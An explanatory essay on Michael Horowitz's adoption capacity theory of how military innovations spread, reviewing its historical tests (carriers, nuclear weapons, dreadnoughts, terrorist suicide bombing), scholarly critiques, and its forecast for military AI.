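# Adoption capacity theory: Michael Horowitz on how military innovations spread, and what it says about AI

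## What does adoption capacity theory claim, and how does it work?

Adoption capacity theory explains why some new ways of fighting spread quickly from one military to another while others hardly spread at all. Michael C. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, developed it in his dissertation, *The diffusion of military power*, and set it out in full in a 2010 book of the same name. He also served from 2022 to 2024 as the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary for force development and emerging capabilities, according to *Michael Horowitz*, a profile from WestExec, a consultancy he advises. His central claim is that an innovation's spread depends on how much money it takes to adopt and how much it forces a military to reorganize.

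Many states do not copy successful weapons, or try and fail. The Soviet Union, for example, spent decades attempting carrier warfare without mastering it. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the balance of power, expected states to copy such weapons quickly because falling behind rivals is dangerous. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz attributes these gaps in adoption more to organizations than to technology. He notes that every country in Europe had access to railroads, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to use them together to project power rapidly. Other armies caught up only by adapting their own organizations.

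### What spreads, and from when

Horowitz studies the spread of major military innovations, which he defines as major changes in the conduct of warfare, relevant to leading militaries, that are meant to turn capabilities into power more efficiently. *Emerging Technology + International Security*, Lin-Greenberg's 2024 MIT lecture slides, explains "conduct of warfare" as the way great powers organize their militaries and plan to fight. By this definition, the innovation was how the Prussians used the telegraph, rather than the technology itself. A state can therefore buy all the right equipment without adopting the innovation. For non-state armed groups, Horowitz uses a looser definition that covers any shift in how an organization plans and conducts attacks, which lets him count suicide bombing as an innovation alongside the battleship.

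Horowitz measures an innovation's spread from its demonstration point, when a first user's action makes its full potential reasonably well known to everyone else. For nuclear weapons, that was the bombing of Hiroshima. The demonstration point need not be the first use. Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, was not strictly the first to use suicide bombing, but Horowitz treats its campaign of the early 1980s as the point when the tactic matured, because of the casualties and press coverage. The demonstration point can also be hard to date. A student reviewer in the *Yale Review of International Studies* objects that aircraft carriers kept evolving, so no single moment showed the world what they could do.

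Diffusion follows, as the innovation passes from its first user to others. Horowitz takes the concept from Everett Rogers, a communication scholar who studied how new methods spread in agriculture. Adoption in such studies often follows an S-curve, with a few risk-takers adopting first, then the majority, then the stragglers. Horowitz differs from most diffusion research in how he treats the ability to adopt. In *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010), he observes that scholars who study the spread of economic policies generally assume that a government can put in place a policy it wants, and ask only why it wants to. He argues that militaries are different because innovations vary in the investment and upheaval they require, and an organization cannot quickly convert the strengths it has into the ones it lacks.

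### Two requirements and one rule

Financial intensity is Horowitz's name for the resources an actor must mobilize to adopt an innovation. It depends mainly on the cost of each unit of hardware. He cites an estimate that a suicide bomb costs about $150, which puts it at the bottom of the scale, while a fleet carrier is near the top. Financial intensity also depends on whether the technology has civilian uses. If it does, companies have their own reasons to develop it, sell it abroad and copy one another. Commercial demand for fast shipping built dense railroad networks around the world in the 19th century, and no army could keep a lasting lead in railroads. Stealth technology has no comparable commercial demand, and since it is also expensive and complex, few states can imitate it.

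In the book, Horowitz describes organizational capital as a "virtual stockpile of change assets". He borrows the idea from business, where analysts estimate a firm's organizational capital by subtracting its physical assets from its stock market value. A military's organizational capital lies in its doctrine, education and training, which it can't buy as hardware. An innovation requires a lot of organizational capital when adopters must recruit different people, train them differently or rewrite their war plans. The same is true when the change threatens the standing of the people in charge, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

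Horowitz estimates how much organizational capital an innovation requires by looking at how much the first adopter had. This is practical, but the estimate rests on a single case. The first adopter may have had far more than the innovation needed, in which case a more rigid organization that adopted it later would show that the estimate was too high.

The rule joins the requirements to what each actor can bring. A state or group that wants an innovation, Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, argues, must have both the money to buy or build the technology and the internal capacity to change its recruiting, training or operations. He states this in words; the symbols here are not his. Let *F* be the financial intensity of the innovation and *R* the organizational capital it requires, and let *m* and *c* be the money and organizational capital that the actor has. Adoption can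 succeed only if

*m* ≥ *F* and *c* ≥ *R*.

Both conditions must hold, so a surplus in one does not make up for a shortfall in the other. A rich navy with *m* far above *F* still fails if *c* falls short of *R*. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since a state that meets both may not want to adopt. Horowitz allows that a state's interests, its information, the threats around it and its domestic politics all affect whether it tries. Lin-Greenberg therefore calls this a supply-side theory, and Andrea and Mauro Gilli's main complaint in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) is that it neglects motive.

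Horowitz also predicts that the greater an innovation's financial intensity, or the more organizational capital it requires, the more slowly it spreads and the less likely any given state is to attempt it. In Horowitz's dissertation, states turn to alliances as adoption becomes more demanding, which makes sense only if they have some idea of what they can manage. The reviewer in the Yale journal therefore seems too harsh in reading the theory as having states launch programs blindly and discover their limits afterward. The reviewer's better objection is that Horowitz defines success in carrier warfare so strictly that France's working carrier does not qualify. A sliding scale of adoption would lose less information than classifying each state as a success or failure.

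### Measuring the ability to change

The idea that organizations differ in their ability to change comes from research on firms. Clayton Christensen studied disk drive makers, and Rebecca Henderson studied makers of photolithographic alignment equipment, which lines up circuit patterns on semiconductor wafers. Both found that established firms coped well with innovations that improved what they already did, which Christensen called sustaining, but often badly with disruptive ones that required new routines. The experience that made these firms good at the old business made them overlook the new one, and left them with many people who had reasons to resist change. Horowitz applies the argument to militaries and terrorist groups, and uses three measures to estimate each one's organizational capital.

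Critical task focus is how narrowly an organization defines its purpose. The political scientist James Q. Wilson found that bureaucracies have trouble changing when they confuse their goal with their usual way of reaching it. Horowitz's example is the U.S. Army in Vietnam, which had come to treat overwhelming firepower as its job. It sent units on search-and-destroy missions, counted bodies to measure success, and struggled to adopt counterinsurgency. The Marines, by contrast, define their objectives broadly. For states, Horowitz measures this focus using internal military documents.

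Horowitz uses budgets to measure experimentation. A military that spends more on research and on trying unfamiliar methods should find it easier to absorb a disruptive one, partly because it already has people whose job is to test such methods. Lin-Greenberg gives the example of Skunk Works, Lockheed's semi-independent aircraft design shop.

Organizational age is the most criticized measure. It comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that stable societies slowly accumulate organized interests that block change, and that defeat or revolution can remove them. Horowitz counts a military's age from the last regime change or the last major war that the state lost, so a centuries-old army that lost such a war five years ago counts as young. He counts a terrorist group's age from its founding. As an organization ages in this sense, it adds layers of command where someone can block a change,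 and more of its members have built careers on particular tactics. They resist new tactics that make their expertise less relevant.

The measures can conflict. For example, a wealthy military that has gone generations without a defeat may score well on experimentation and badly on age, so the overall assessment depends on how much weight each measure gets.

### Responses other than adoption

A state that cannot meet the requirements, or would rather not, can try to counter the innovation, form an alliance, or become neutral. Albert Chavez's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, in Strategic Studies Quarterly, quotes Horowitz as writing that submarines and anti-ship missiles are a far more popular response to aircraft carriers than building carriers. A state can ally either with the innovator or against it. It gives up some freedom of action instead of taking on the burden of adoption, and may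 get the technology and know-how sooner through its partner. Terrorist groups have fewer alternatives, because they exist to fight and most are too small to protect one another.

These options matter to the theory because a state that decides not to adopt an innovation can still affect the balance of power by what it does instead. If half the world's naval powers ally with the country that has a new kind of ship, the balance shifts even though none of them builds one.

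### Who gains

Lin-Greenberg sorts innovations by whether each requirement is low or high. The first-mover advantage in the table is the edge the first adopter keeps until rivals catch up.

| Financial intensity | Organizational capital required | Speed of spread | First-mover advantage | Effect on the balance of power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Short | Small and brief | Chemical weapons |
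| High | Low | Medium | Relatively short | Favors existing powers | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Relatively long | Threatens existing powers | Blitzkrieg, suicide bombing |
| High | High | Slow | Relatively long | Large and lasting disruption | Carrier warfare |

Real cases do not always fall into a corner. Horowitz places the battleships of the early 20th century in the middle on both counts.

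The longer the first adopter is the only one with an innovation, the more it gains. But later adopters face lower barriers, because others have already made the mistakes and they may have no outdated force to replace. The speed of spread also affects wars, which may be short if only one side has the innovation but are likely to be more intense if both do. The machine gun helped the attacker when only one side had it, but when both sides had it, along with barbed wire, it helped produce the trenches of the First World War.

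The most consequential prediction is in the two middle rows. When adoption mainly requires money, states that already have it pull further ahead, and everyone else has to ally with them or do without. When adoption mainly requires reorganization, wealth helps much less and past success can get in the way. Officers in a leading military struggle to argue for major change because they are winning by every current standard, and the senior people who would have to approve the change owe their rank to the old methods. The coding of age builds in this effect, since a military that keeps winning its wars is counted as older and older. A smaller rival less committed to the old methods can overtake the leading military, and Horowitz expects conflict to become more likely when power shifts like this.

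### Is the argument circular?

The theory depends on measuring how much organizational capital an actor has, and the reviewer in the Yale journal doubts that anyone can. The reviewer complains that Horowitz never properly defines the concept and that the three measures leave out obvious candidates, such as how well educated the workforce is. With so vague a concept, an analyst can easily conclude that a navy had the organizational capital because it succeeded, or lacked it because it failed, which would make the theory impossible to disprove.

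Horowitz recognizes that the theory would be circular if capacity were inferred from adoption. In his article on terrorist groups, he insists on separating a group's organizational capital from whether it adopted the innovation, and calls for measuring capacity just before the innovation appears. He also raises the charge of circularity against explanations based on an open military culture, so it is fair to hold his own measures to the same standard.

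Research budgets are the measure least open to hindsight, because later success cannot alter what a defense ministry spent in the year before a demonstration point. Spending is only a rough guide to experimentation, though, since a navy can spend heavily on research into better versions of the ships it already has. For terrorist groups, Horowitz concedes that the evidence on experimentation is anecdotal. Critical task focus is more open to hindsight. The documents may well predate the innovation, but someone has to judge how broadly they define a military's purpose, and a coder who knows which militaries succeeded may read their statements as broader. For Hezbollah, Horowitz had no reliable doctrine to read and relied on another scholar's suggestion that the group initially saw its mission broadly.

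Age avoids circularity almost entirely, since lost wars and founding dates are matters of record, but it may not measure rigidity. Gilli and Gilli, in *Authors' Response* (2015), point out that Horowitz computed the age of each terrorist group by subtracting its founding year from 2006. Two groups that each lasted a single year, one founded in 1983 and the other in 2005, therefore get ages of 23 and 1, although neither had time to develop a bureaucracy. Horowitz replied that he is comparing groups founded before the innovation's debut with groups founded after it. This comparison keeps the measure independent of the outcome, but it abandons the original standard for the younger groups, which did not exist just before the innovation appeared and so had no capacity to measure. The core of the Gillis' objection is that a founding date reflects the conditions in which a group formed as well as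 its internal habits.

The Gillis would rather use size than age. They note that Christensen wrote about the troubles of large firms and gave examples of young firms that failed to adapt and old firms that succeeded. Horowitz answered that he had drawn on a wider literature, particularly Henderson's work. But Henderson writes of "large established firms", and a footnote in Horowitz's article had allowed that size might make disruptive innovations harder to adopt, though the data to check this were lacking. The Gillis then collected data on size, but the data were coarse. Horowitz objected that their second-lowest category, which runs from one hundred to one thousand members, lumps together groups of very different sizes.

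## Does the historical evidence support the theory?

Horowitz tests the theory on four innovations that differ in what they require of adopters. States adopted the aircraft carrier, nuclear weapons, and the fleet of big-gun battleships that began with Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, while terrorist groups adopted suicide bombing. The state cases mostly turned out as he predicts, but motive or geography can also explain much of what happened. Suicide bombing should be a cleaner test of the organizational half of the theory because almost any group can afford it, but the statistical evidence from it is weak.

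### Carrier warfare

Horowitz rates carrier warfare high in both cost and organizational demands. The theory therefore predicts that it will spread slowly, that whoever masters it first will keep a long lead, and that a leading navy committed to older methods will struggle.

Britain invented the aircraft carrier, and HMS *Argus*, which entered service in 1918, was the first with a full-length flight deck. When the major naval powers signed the Washington treaty in February 1922, neither the United States nor Japan had operated a carrier. Both relied mostly on what they could learn from the British, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine*.

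The Royal Navy nonetheless valued the carrier almost entirely for its spotter planes, which helped battleships aim their guns. Battleships dominated the fleet, and its admirals had made their careers in them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and realized that a carrier could strike on its own as a mobile airfield. Horowitz uses this case in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* to argue that a navy can invent a technology and still fail to see how best to use it.

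Other accounts are similar. *War on the Waves*, in Military Strategy Magazine, describes the three navies as having similar technology and attributes the loss of Britain's early lead to its slowness in adapting its command structure and doctrine. Van Tol (1997), in *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation*, also judges the Royal Navy less successful than the U.S. Navy, though he gives weight to technology and operations as well as organization.

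This history gives stronger support to the claim that organization matters than to Horowitz's way of measuring it. On a plain reading, his age measure barely separates the British and American navies of the 1920s, because the last major war Britain had lost was arguably the American War of Independence, which also created the United States. The difference between the two navies has to come from his other measures, such as how narrowly each defined its purpose. His measures don't include command structure, even though Britain, unlike the United States and Japan, had an independent air force between the wars, which complicated the navy's control over its own aircraft.

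Geography also gave the Pacific powers a stronger reason to want mobile airfields. Japan had to defend a chain of islands from the Kurils to Taiwan and its new colonies in Micronesia, and the United States had interests in Northeast Asia but no air bases there, as the Association for Asian Studies' *Passing the Baton* explains. Geography cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain lacked bases in the region too. But Britain also had to plan for war in European waters, where land-based aircraft were closer.

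After the Second World War, more navies acquired carriers than learned to fight with them. Carrier warfare requires a navy to run the ship, launch and recover planes, and coordinate with the rest of the fleet at the same time. By 2018 the Chinese navy had been working on this for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgment, was only beginning to get good at it. Carriers require both money and reorganization, so we can't tell from their rarity alone which requirement stops most states. The Soviet case is the most useful evidence, because a superpower that spent decades trying and still failed probably lacked something other than money.

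How slowly carrier warfare spread depends partly on the definition of success. The reviewer in the Yale Review of International Studies reads Horowitz as requiring a supercarrier escorted by three frigates and a submarine, which leaves the United States as the only successful adopter. Even if France's smaller carrier also counts, the list is short, so the prediction of slow spread holds. The strict definition is a bigger problem for the theory's account of who succeeds, because a navy that built exactly the modest carrier it wanted would count as a failure. Its choice would then be wrongly explained as a weakness in its organization.

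### Nuclear weapons and the problem of motive

Horowitz codes nuclear weapons as high in cost but low in organizational demands, since even a crude bomb is enormously powerful and a military needs comparatively little skill to use one. The theory predicts that the bomb will widen the gap between the major powers and everyone else. It also predicts that more states will become able to build one as the spread of information and scientific experience lowers the cost. Chavez's review in Strategic Studies Quarterly adds that a state can spread the cost of a nuclear program over many years and still end up with a weapon that matters, while a navy that builds battleships or carriers this slowly may find them outdated.

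The broad pattern fits, but cost cannot be the only thing holding states back. Horowitz acknowledges that many states that could build nuclear weapons have chosen to rely on an alliance with the United States. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs 2014) examines how serious a threat each potential nuclear state faced, how strong it was relative to its adversaries, and how much protection its allies gave it. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." It also quotes Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who as Pakistan's prime minister said in 1974 that his country would not risk its economic future on a nuclear program if its conventional arms kept it secure. Bhutto took the cost seriously but thought insecurity could justify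 it.

The two Koreas are another example. North Korea built a bomb despite having one of the world's poorest economies. South Korea had a nuclear program and, according to the Yale reviewer, who draws on Monteiro and Debs, gave it up once the United States extended nuclear protection.

Horowitz replies that motive may predict which states try to adopt an innovation, but not which of them succeed. He adds that threats are hard to observe directly, so analysts are tempted to treat adoption as evidence that a state felt threatened. This is a fair answer on South Korea, which stopped before anyone could learn whether it would have succeeded. North Korea is harder to explain, because it tried and succeeded with very little money. Horowitz can point to the falling cost of a bomb, or argue that a dictatorship can put a large share of a small economy into one program.

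But if a government can raise much more money when it is frightened, financial capacity depends partly on motive. The Yale reviewer notes that states typically spend between 1 and 10 percent of GDP on their militaries, so one country could have ten times as much money to put into an innovation as another of equal wealth. An analyst therefore needs to know how badly a state wants a bomb to predict whether it can afford one, and the theory doesn't address how badly states want one.

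### The dreadnought fleets

Horowitz codes the battlefleet as medium on both requirements, which makes it the middle case. He treats the torpedo boats and submarines of the same period as a separate innovation. He finds that the battlefleet spread as the theory predicts, at a moderate pace and with only a limited advantage for Britain. The new design made older battleships obsolete. Rising navies such as Germany's had no large outdated fleet to replace, and they gained on the British after an initial period of inferiority.

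Smaller powers also bought dreadnoughts quickly. Erhart's *The 'Loose Dreadnoughts'* describes how Brazil ordered two from British shipbuilders in 1907, only a year after the first one appeared, with a design meant to be the most powerful in the world. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2017) reports that a rubber and coffee boom had filled Brazil's treasury, and that Argentina and Chile rushed to order ships of their own. These purchases show that a country can acquire battleships without the industry to build them. They are much weaker evidence about organization, because a country that buys a battleship may still be unable to fight with it as part of a fleet.

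The case is also a weak test of the theory. Rapid adoption of carriers would have been evidence against the theory, and so would the failure of a tactic that costs almost nothing to reach groups flexible enough to use it. It is hard to say what pace of adoption would have been too fast or too slow for an innovation between these two extremes.

### Suicide bombing

Horowitz codes suicide bombing as very cheap but organizationally demanding. Groups have to recruit and train people differently, and to accept that they will lose a member in every attack. If money is no obstacle, differences in adoption should reflect differences in organizational capital, and young groups should adopt the tactic more often than old ones.

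To test this, Horowitz began with 823 terrorist groups in a database covering 1968 to 2006. He kept only those that had attacked more than once and killed at least one person, to screen out groups that barely existed. That left 233, of which 41 had used suicide attacks. He then ran a logistic regression, a method that estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with other variables. In the simplest version, the only variable is the group's age in years, and the probability of adoption, *p*, follows from

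ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −0.407 − 0.066 × age.

Each additional year of a group's age lowers its odds of adopting suicide bombing by about 6 percent. When Horowitz controls for the groups' motivations, their links to Al Qaeda and several locations, the coefficient for age shrinks to −0.048 but remains statistically significant. Nationalist groups are no more likely to adopt than others. This counts against the political scientist Robert Pape's argument that foreign occupation drives suicide bombing. Pape had studied only groups that used it.

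The effect of a group's age depends on whether the group is religious. For a religious group, the estimated probability of adoption is 50 to 60 percent in the first five years, 27 percent by year 15 and 15 percent by year 22. For a non-religious group, the probability never exceeds 7.5 percent in the first five years, and its decline with age is not statistically significant.

Horowitz's explanation is that religious networks passed on the know-how. In 1992, for example, Israel deported 415 Palestinians to Lebanon, most of them members of Hamas, and they apparently trained there with Hezbollah. A non-religious group might be flexible enough to adopt the tactic but have nobody to learn it from. This is plausible, but it narrows the finding considerably. Of the 75 religious groups in the data, 69 were Islamic, so the age effect comes mostly from one set of connected movements. The Tamil Tigers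 of Sri Lanka, who were not religiously motivated, carried out 191 suicide attacks between 1981 and 2003, more than any other group. Horowitz reconciles them with his theory by noting that they were young when the tactic appeared and that some members had trained with groups in the Middle East and North Africa.

Some older groups behaved as Horowitz expects. The Basque group ETA and the Provisional IRA never adopted suicide bombing. Fatah, the leading Palestinian faction, adopted it years after its younger rivals, and only after creating a new unit, the Al Aqsa Martyrs Brigade.

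### What the age variable measures

Andrea and Mauro Gilli reexamined the data in a 2014 article and concluded that the case does not support the theory once they correct the research design. The most serious problem is the age variable, which counts years up to 2006 even for groups that collapsed decades earlier.

The effect on the results is large. In the Gillis' example of two groups that were each active for a single year, one founded in 1983 and the other in 2005, the coding gives ages of 23 and 1. Putting these into the simplest model gives

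- founded in 1983: −0.407 − 0.066 × 23 = −1.925, a probability of about 13 percent;
- founded in 2005: −0.407 − 0.066 × 1 = −0.473, a probability of about 38 percent.

The model predicts that the newer group is three times as likely to adopt, and bureaucracy cannot explain the difference. The coding is just as odd for Hezbollah, Horowitz's example of a young and flexible adopter. Hezbollah launched its first suicide attack in 1982, the year it was founded, but the regression lists its age as 24.

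Founding dates also matter for reasons unrelated to flexibility. In *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, Gilli and Gilli (2015) point out that 18 of the 41 adopters were founded after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The wars that followed may have produced groups that wanted to use suicide attacks from the start. Newer groups had also seen more suicide attacks. A group active from 1977 to 1987 would have witnessed very few, while one active from 1987 to 1997 would have seen the campaigns of the Tamil Tigers and Hamas.

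Horowitz had anticipated part of this objection in his original article, which listed each adopter's age when it first used the tactic. Most were young, even in the early years. But the list leaves out groups that never adopted the tactic, so it cannot show that young groups adopted it at a higher rate. Many terrorist groups are short-lived, so most adopters might be young because most groups are.

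In his January 2015 reply, which the Gillis quote, Horowitz defends his comparison of groups founded before and after 1981. He also reran the analysis with a control for each group's last year of activity, and without groups that had disappeared before 1987. The Gillis welcome these tests because they deal with unequal exposure to the tactic, but object that the tests still cannot separate flexible groups from groups that formed to use it. They are right. The original regression also depends on whether a group was founded in 1995 or 2005, which should not matter if the core prediction concerns the divide at 1981.

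The strongest evidence for Horowitz's theory therefore comes from the few groups founded before 1981 that survived long enough to see others use suicide bombing. Fatah, ETA and the Provisional IRA all had years to copy it. There are too few of these groups to draw many statistical conclusions from, and their reasons for adopting or rejecting suicide bombing are open to dispute.

### Unable or unwilling?

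Horowitz assumed that all terrorist groups are interested in new tactics, because they fight constantly and risk extinction. If that is wrong, his analysis counts groups that did not want to use suicide bombing as groups that could not. The Gillis propose that groups turn to suicide bombing when they face armies too well protected for ordinary attacks. They measure an army's protection by its mechanization, the number of tanks and other armored vehicles per hundred soldiers. Groups facing more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. When the Gillis included mechanization in the analysis, the theory's key variable was not significant at the 5 percent level in 7 of 9 models.

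Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack stationary targets such as bases and police stations, and that the number of tanks an army has is a poor measure of how well those targets are guarded. He also noted that the mechanization data end in 2001, before the decade in which suicide bombing was most common. He argued that since terrorism is a weapon of the weak, it is unsurprising that groups that use it face strong armies.

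The Gillis paper answers that a country which armors its patrols is unlikely to leave its bases unprotected. It counts 64.5 percent of suicide attacks as aimed at security targets and another 12.2 percent at political ones. It leaves out later data because countries spent more on their militaries in response to suicide bombing. The relationship still holds when using mechanization levels from 1981, before the first attack, and when controlling for wealth and type of government. Being weak is clearly not enough to make a group adopt the tactic, since 192 of the 233 groups never did.

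The Gillis make a good case that motive matters, but they do not show that organization is irrelevant. With only 41 adopters, an effect can lose statistical significance because the data are too limited to estimate it precisely. Their tests of group size also count against the theory. If large organizations are more rigid, they should adopt less often, but the Gillis find that size has either no effect or a positive one. Horowitz's own tests gave similar results. He suggested that a group may need to be large enough to adopt the tactic but small enough to innovate, which is reasonable, though he offered this explanation after seeing the results.

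The Provisional IRA shows how hard it is to separate ability from willingness. Its documents listed keeping its volunteers safe and avoiding civilian casualties among the standards for a successful operation. Horowitz treats these standards as a narrow critical task that made the group rigid. But a group that wants to keep its members alive and avoid angering the public also has less reason to use suicide bombing. The IRA did force people to drive car bombs by threatening their families, so it saw some use in a human-delivered bomb. The regression cannot show whether the group was unable or merely unwilling to sacrifice its own members this way.

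The Gillis reject the theory's account of suicide bombing but not the theory as a whole. They say that organizational factors affect the spread of military innovations in general, and in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (*Security Studies*, February 2016) they drew on Horowitz's work to argue that organizational obstacles slow the spread of drone warfare. The article adds industrial and infrastructural constraints, so a state with enough money and a flexible military may still lack the industry and supporting systems that drone warfare requires.

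## What did Horowitz forecast for military AI?

In May 2018, Horowitz applied the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He focused on narrow AI, meaning systems built for one constrained task, such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. He expected narrow systems to affect militaries most over the following two decades, and largely set aside more general AI because researchers disagreed widely about when it would arrive.

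Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly and narrow the gaps between militaries if civilian technology drove its development. If the most important systems had only military uses, he expected them to spread slowly and favor the countries already ahead.

### An enabling technology

Horowitz compares AI to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internal combustion engine, rather than to a missile or a tank. AI can steer a vehicle, sort images or help commanders coordinate an operation. Each use has its own cost and disrupts different people, so how hard AI is to adopt depends on the use.

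He also cautions that AI is not itself a major military innovation, and that no military had yet used it in a way that would count as one. Military AI had not even reached the equivalent of the tank's first use in the First World War, let alone blitzkrieg, the German method of combining tanks with other arms.

Without a demonstration point or a first adopter, nobody could estimate what adopting AI would require, as Horowitz had for aircraft carriers, so the theory needs adapting. He asks instead how AI might change warfare, which militaries could reorganize to use it, and how quickly it would spread. His answers depend on guesses about where the technology was heading, so the forecast is much less precise than his historical work.

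### Why the cost could be high or low

Software usually spreads more easily than hardware. A pilot on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone. Horowitz points out that a version flown by an algorithm would look the same from outside, because only the software would differ. Once someone has written that software, others can copy it cheaply.

Developers need powerful computers to train an AI algorithm, and more complex algorithms need more computing power. The finished algorithm can run on far less, so a military that can get a finished model spends much less than one that must train its own. If computing becomes cheaper, more countries with advanced technology companies will be able to train their own models. If it remains too expensive for companies in most countries, AI will spread mainly through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage.

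Horowitz expected civilian demand to speed the spread of AI, as it did with railroads. Companies want AI for uses as varied as farming and stock trading, and some give their work to the public, as Google did in 2015 with its TensorFlow machine-learning software. Companies can also pay engineers more than militaries can, so Horowitz thought armed forces might have to turn to companies for advanced AI. He suggested that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or fast followers.

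The financial requirement for AI is unclear because it depends on the price of computing, whether anyone will share or sell a finished model, and how much work a civilian model needs before a military can rely on it. Horowitz did not predict how these would turn out.

### Which uses threaten careers

Organizational demands also vary by use. Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone video with algorithms, was one of the easier uses to adopt. Horowitz calls it a sustaining innovation because it speeds up an existing job without threatening any high-status group or changing how the military services operate.

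Battle-management systems, which would help commanders coordinate many units at machine speed, require more change. To use them, a military has to recruit, train and promote people who understand both military operations and the algorithms. Horowitz cites Stephen Rosen, a scholar of military innovation, who found that promoting people with new expertise is critical to adopting new ways of fighting.

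Swarms, large groups of coordinated drones, could be even more disruptive. Since the Second World War, modern militaries have moved toward smaller numbers of expensive, high-quality systems. A shift to many cheap ones could change which jobs carry the most status and which lead to senior command. Horowitz notes that the U.S. Air Force, dominated by fighter pilots, had already hesitated to invest in drones.

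Horowitz's main warning sign was the U.S. Navy's decision about the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously. The Navy could have developed it into an advanced armed drone, but spent the available money on the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed aircraft such as the F-35. Horowitz calls this a possible "canary in the coal mine" for American military decline. The choice fits his theory, since a refueling drone supports pilots while an armed one might replace them. But the Navy may simply have needed refueling aircraft more.

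Horowitz says more about motive here than he did in his study of terrorist groups. Wealthy countries with small populations or high labor costs, such as Australia and Canada, can use machines to make up for a lack of recruits. Democracies can put fewer soldiers at risk, and autocracies can depend less on soldiers they do not trust. If nearly every kind of government wants military AI, as he argues, differences in adoption should mostly reflect ability to adopt it. He made a similar assumption about terrorist groups, which was one of the weakest parts of that study.

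### The two scenarios

| | Civilian technology drives military AI | The most important AI is exclusive to militaries |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of spread | Fast | Slow |
| First-mover advantage | Short | Long, especially if a breakthrough depends on large amounts of computing |
| Who gains | Countries with advanced information economies, including middle powers | Leading militaries such as those of the United States, China and Russia, though their ranking could change |
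| Type of competition | Many countries and companies, as in steel and chemicals in the late 19th century | Mostly among the great powers |

Horowitz had several reasons to take the military-only scenario seriously. Battle-management systems may have no close civilian equivalent. Complex military systems often include parts that nobody sells commercially, and building them can require classified information. Even image recognition, which companies use widely, may need extra protection against hacking and deception in war. He still thought military AI might be easier to copy than stealth technology, which he considered an outlier.

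Horowitz expected organizational demands to be high whether many countries had similar algorithms or only a few had them. If everyone has similar algorithms, the advantage goes to the military that uses them best. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had worked out a better way to use them together. If only a few countries have the algorithms, one of them can still fail to reorganize around the technology. Horowitz thought this risk was greatest for the United States, as the leading military power, and feared that it could repeat the Royal Navy's experience with the carrier.

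Horowitz's forecast of fast spread and a short lead for the first user in the civilian scenario is hard to reconcile with his own theory. The theory predicts that an innovation that is cheap but organizationally demanding will spread at a medium pace and give its first user a relatively long lead, as blitzkrieg did. The most sensible reading is that the algorithms would spread quickly while effective ways of fighting with them would spread more slowly. In that case, equal access to AI might do little to narrow the gaps in military power.

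Horowitz also expected pressure to race in both scenarios. If AI spreads slowly, countries will fear that a rival could gain a lead they cannot quickly close. If it spreads fast, they will feel they have to hurry to keep up. Governments can watch a rival build an aircraft carrier, but they cannot easily measure its progress in AI, so they may assume the worst.

Horowitz briefly considers artificial general intelligence, a system that could handle a broad range of problems rather than one narrow task. Building it first would be decisive if it let a country lock in military or economic leadership before others caught up. Horowitz thinks such a large lead is unlikely but gives little argument for this. His theory offers this view only limited support, because it allows for long leads when an innovation is both expensive and organizationally demanding.

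### What would count against the forecast?

Neither fast nor slow spread would refute the forecast on its own, because fast spread would fit the civilian scenario and slow spread would fit the military-only one. The forecast does rule out some combinations, such as civilian AI proving central to military power but spreading very slowly. To test this, an analyst must establish where a system's technology came from before looking at how quickly it spread. Otherwise, anyone could explain away slow adoption by saying the technology must have been military. The analyst must also test each system separately, since a single drone might combine commercial image recognition with a classified radio.

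| Prediction | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| AI based on civilian technology spreads fast | Middle powers deploy systems based on commercial AI soon after the leaders do | Countries with the same commercial AI try for many years but cannot build comparable systems |
| AI exclusive to militaries spreads slowly | Rivals with strong AI companies spend years failing to match a leader's battle-management system | Several rivals quickly build equivalents without stealing the technology or getting it from an ally |
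| Organizational demands are high in both scenarios | Militaries with similar AI perform very differently, and those that change training and promotion do best | Militaries gain large advantages by adding AI to existing units without changing careers or force structure |
| Countries feel pressure to race in both scenarios | Governments speed up deployment because they fear falling behind | Major powers see rivals advancing but feel little need to respond |
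| No country gains a decisive lead in general AI | Others catch up before the first country can lock in its advantage | The first country gains lasting military or economic dominance |

Horowitz gave no probability for either scenario and no date by which one should prevail, so a few years of slow adoption would prove little. His prediction about organizations is easier to test because it applies however the technology develops.

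### Will general-purpose technology narrow the gaps?

In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, and Allan Dafoe, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, take the comparison with electricity further and reach a different conclusion. They argue that general-purpose technologies change militaries slowly, across many activities, and partly by making factories more productive. They dispute Horowitz's suggestion that commercially driven AI could narrow the gaps between militaries, though they acknowledge that he also saw computing costs as a possible obstacle. Beyond generators, an army that wants to electrify needs engineers, suppliers and infrastructure for many different uses, and most of these come from the civilian economy. A leading military with strong civilian industry may therefore keep or extend its lead.

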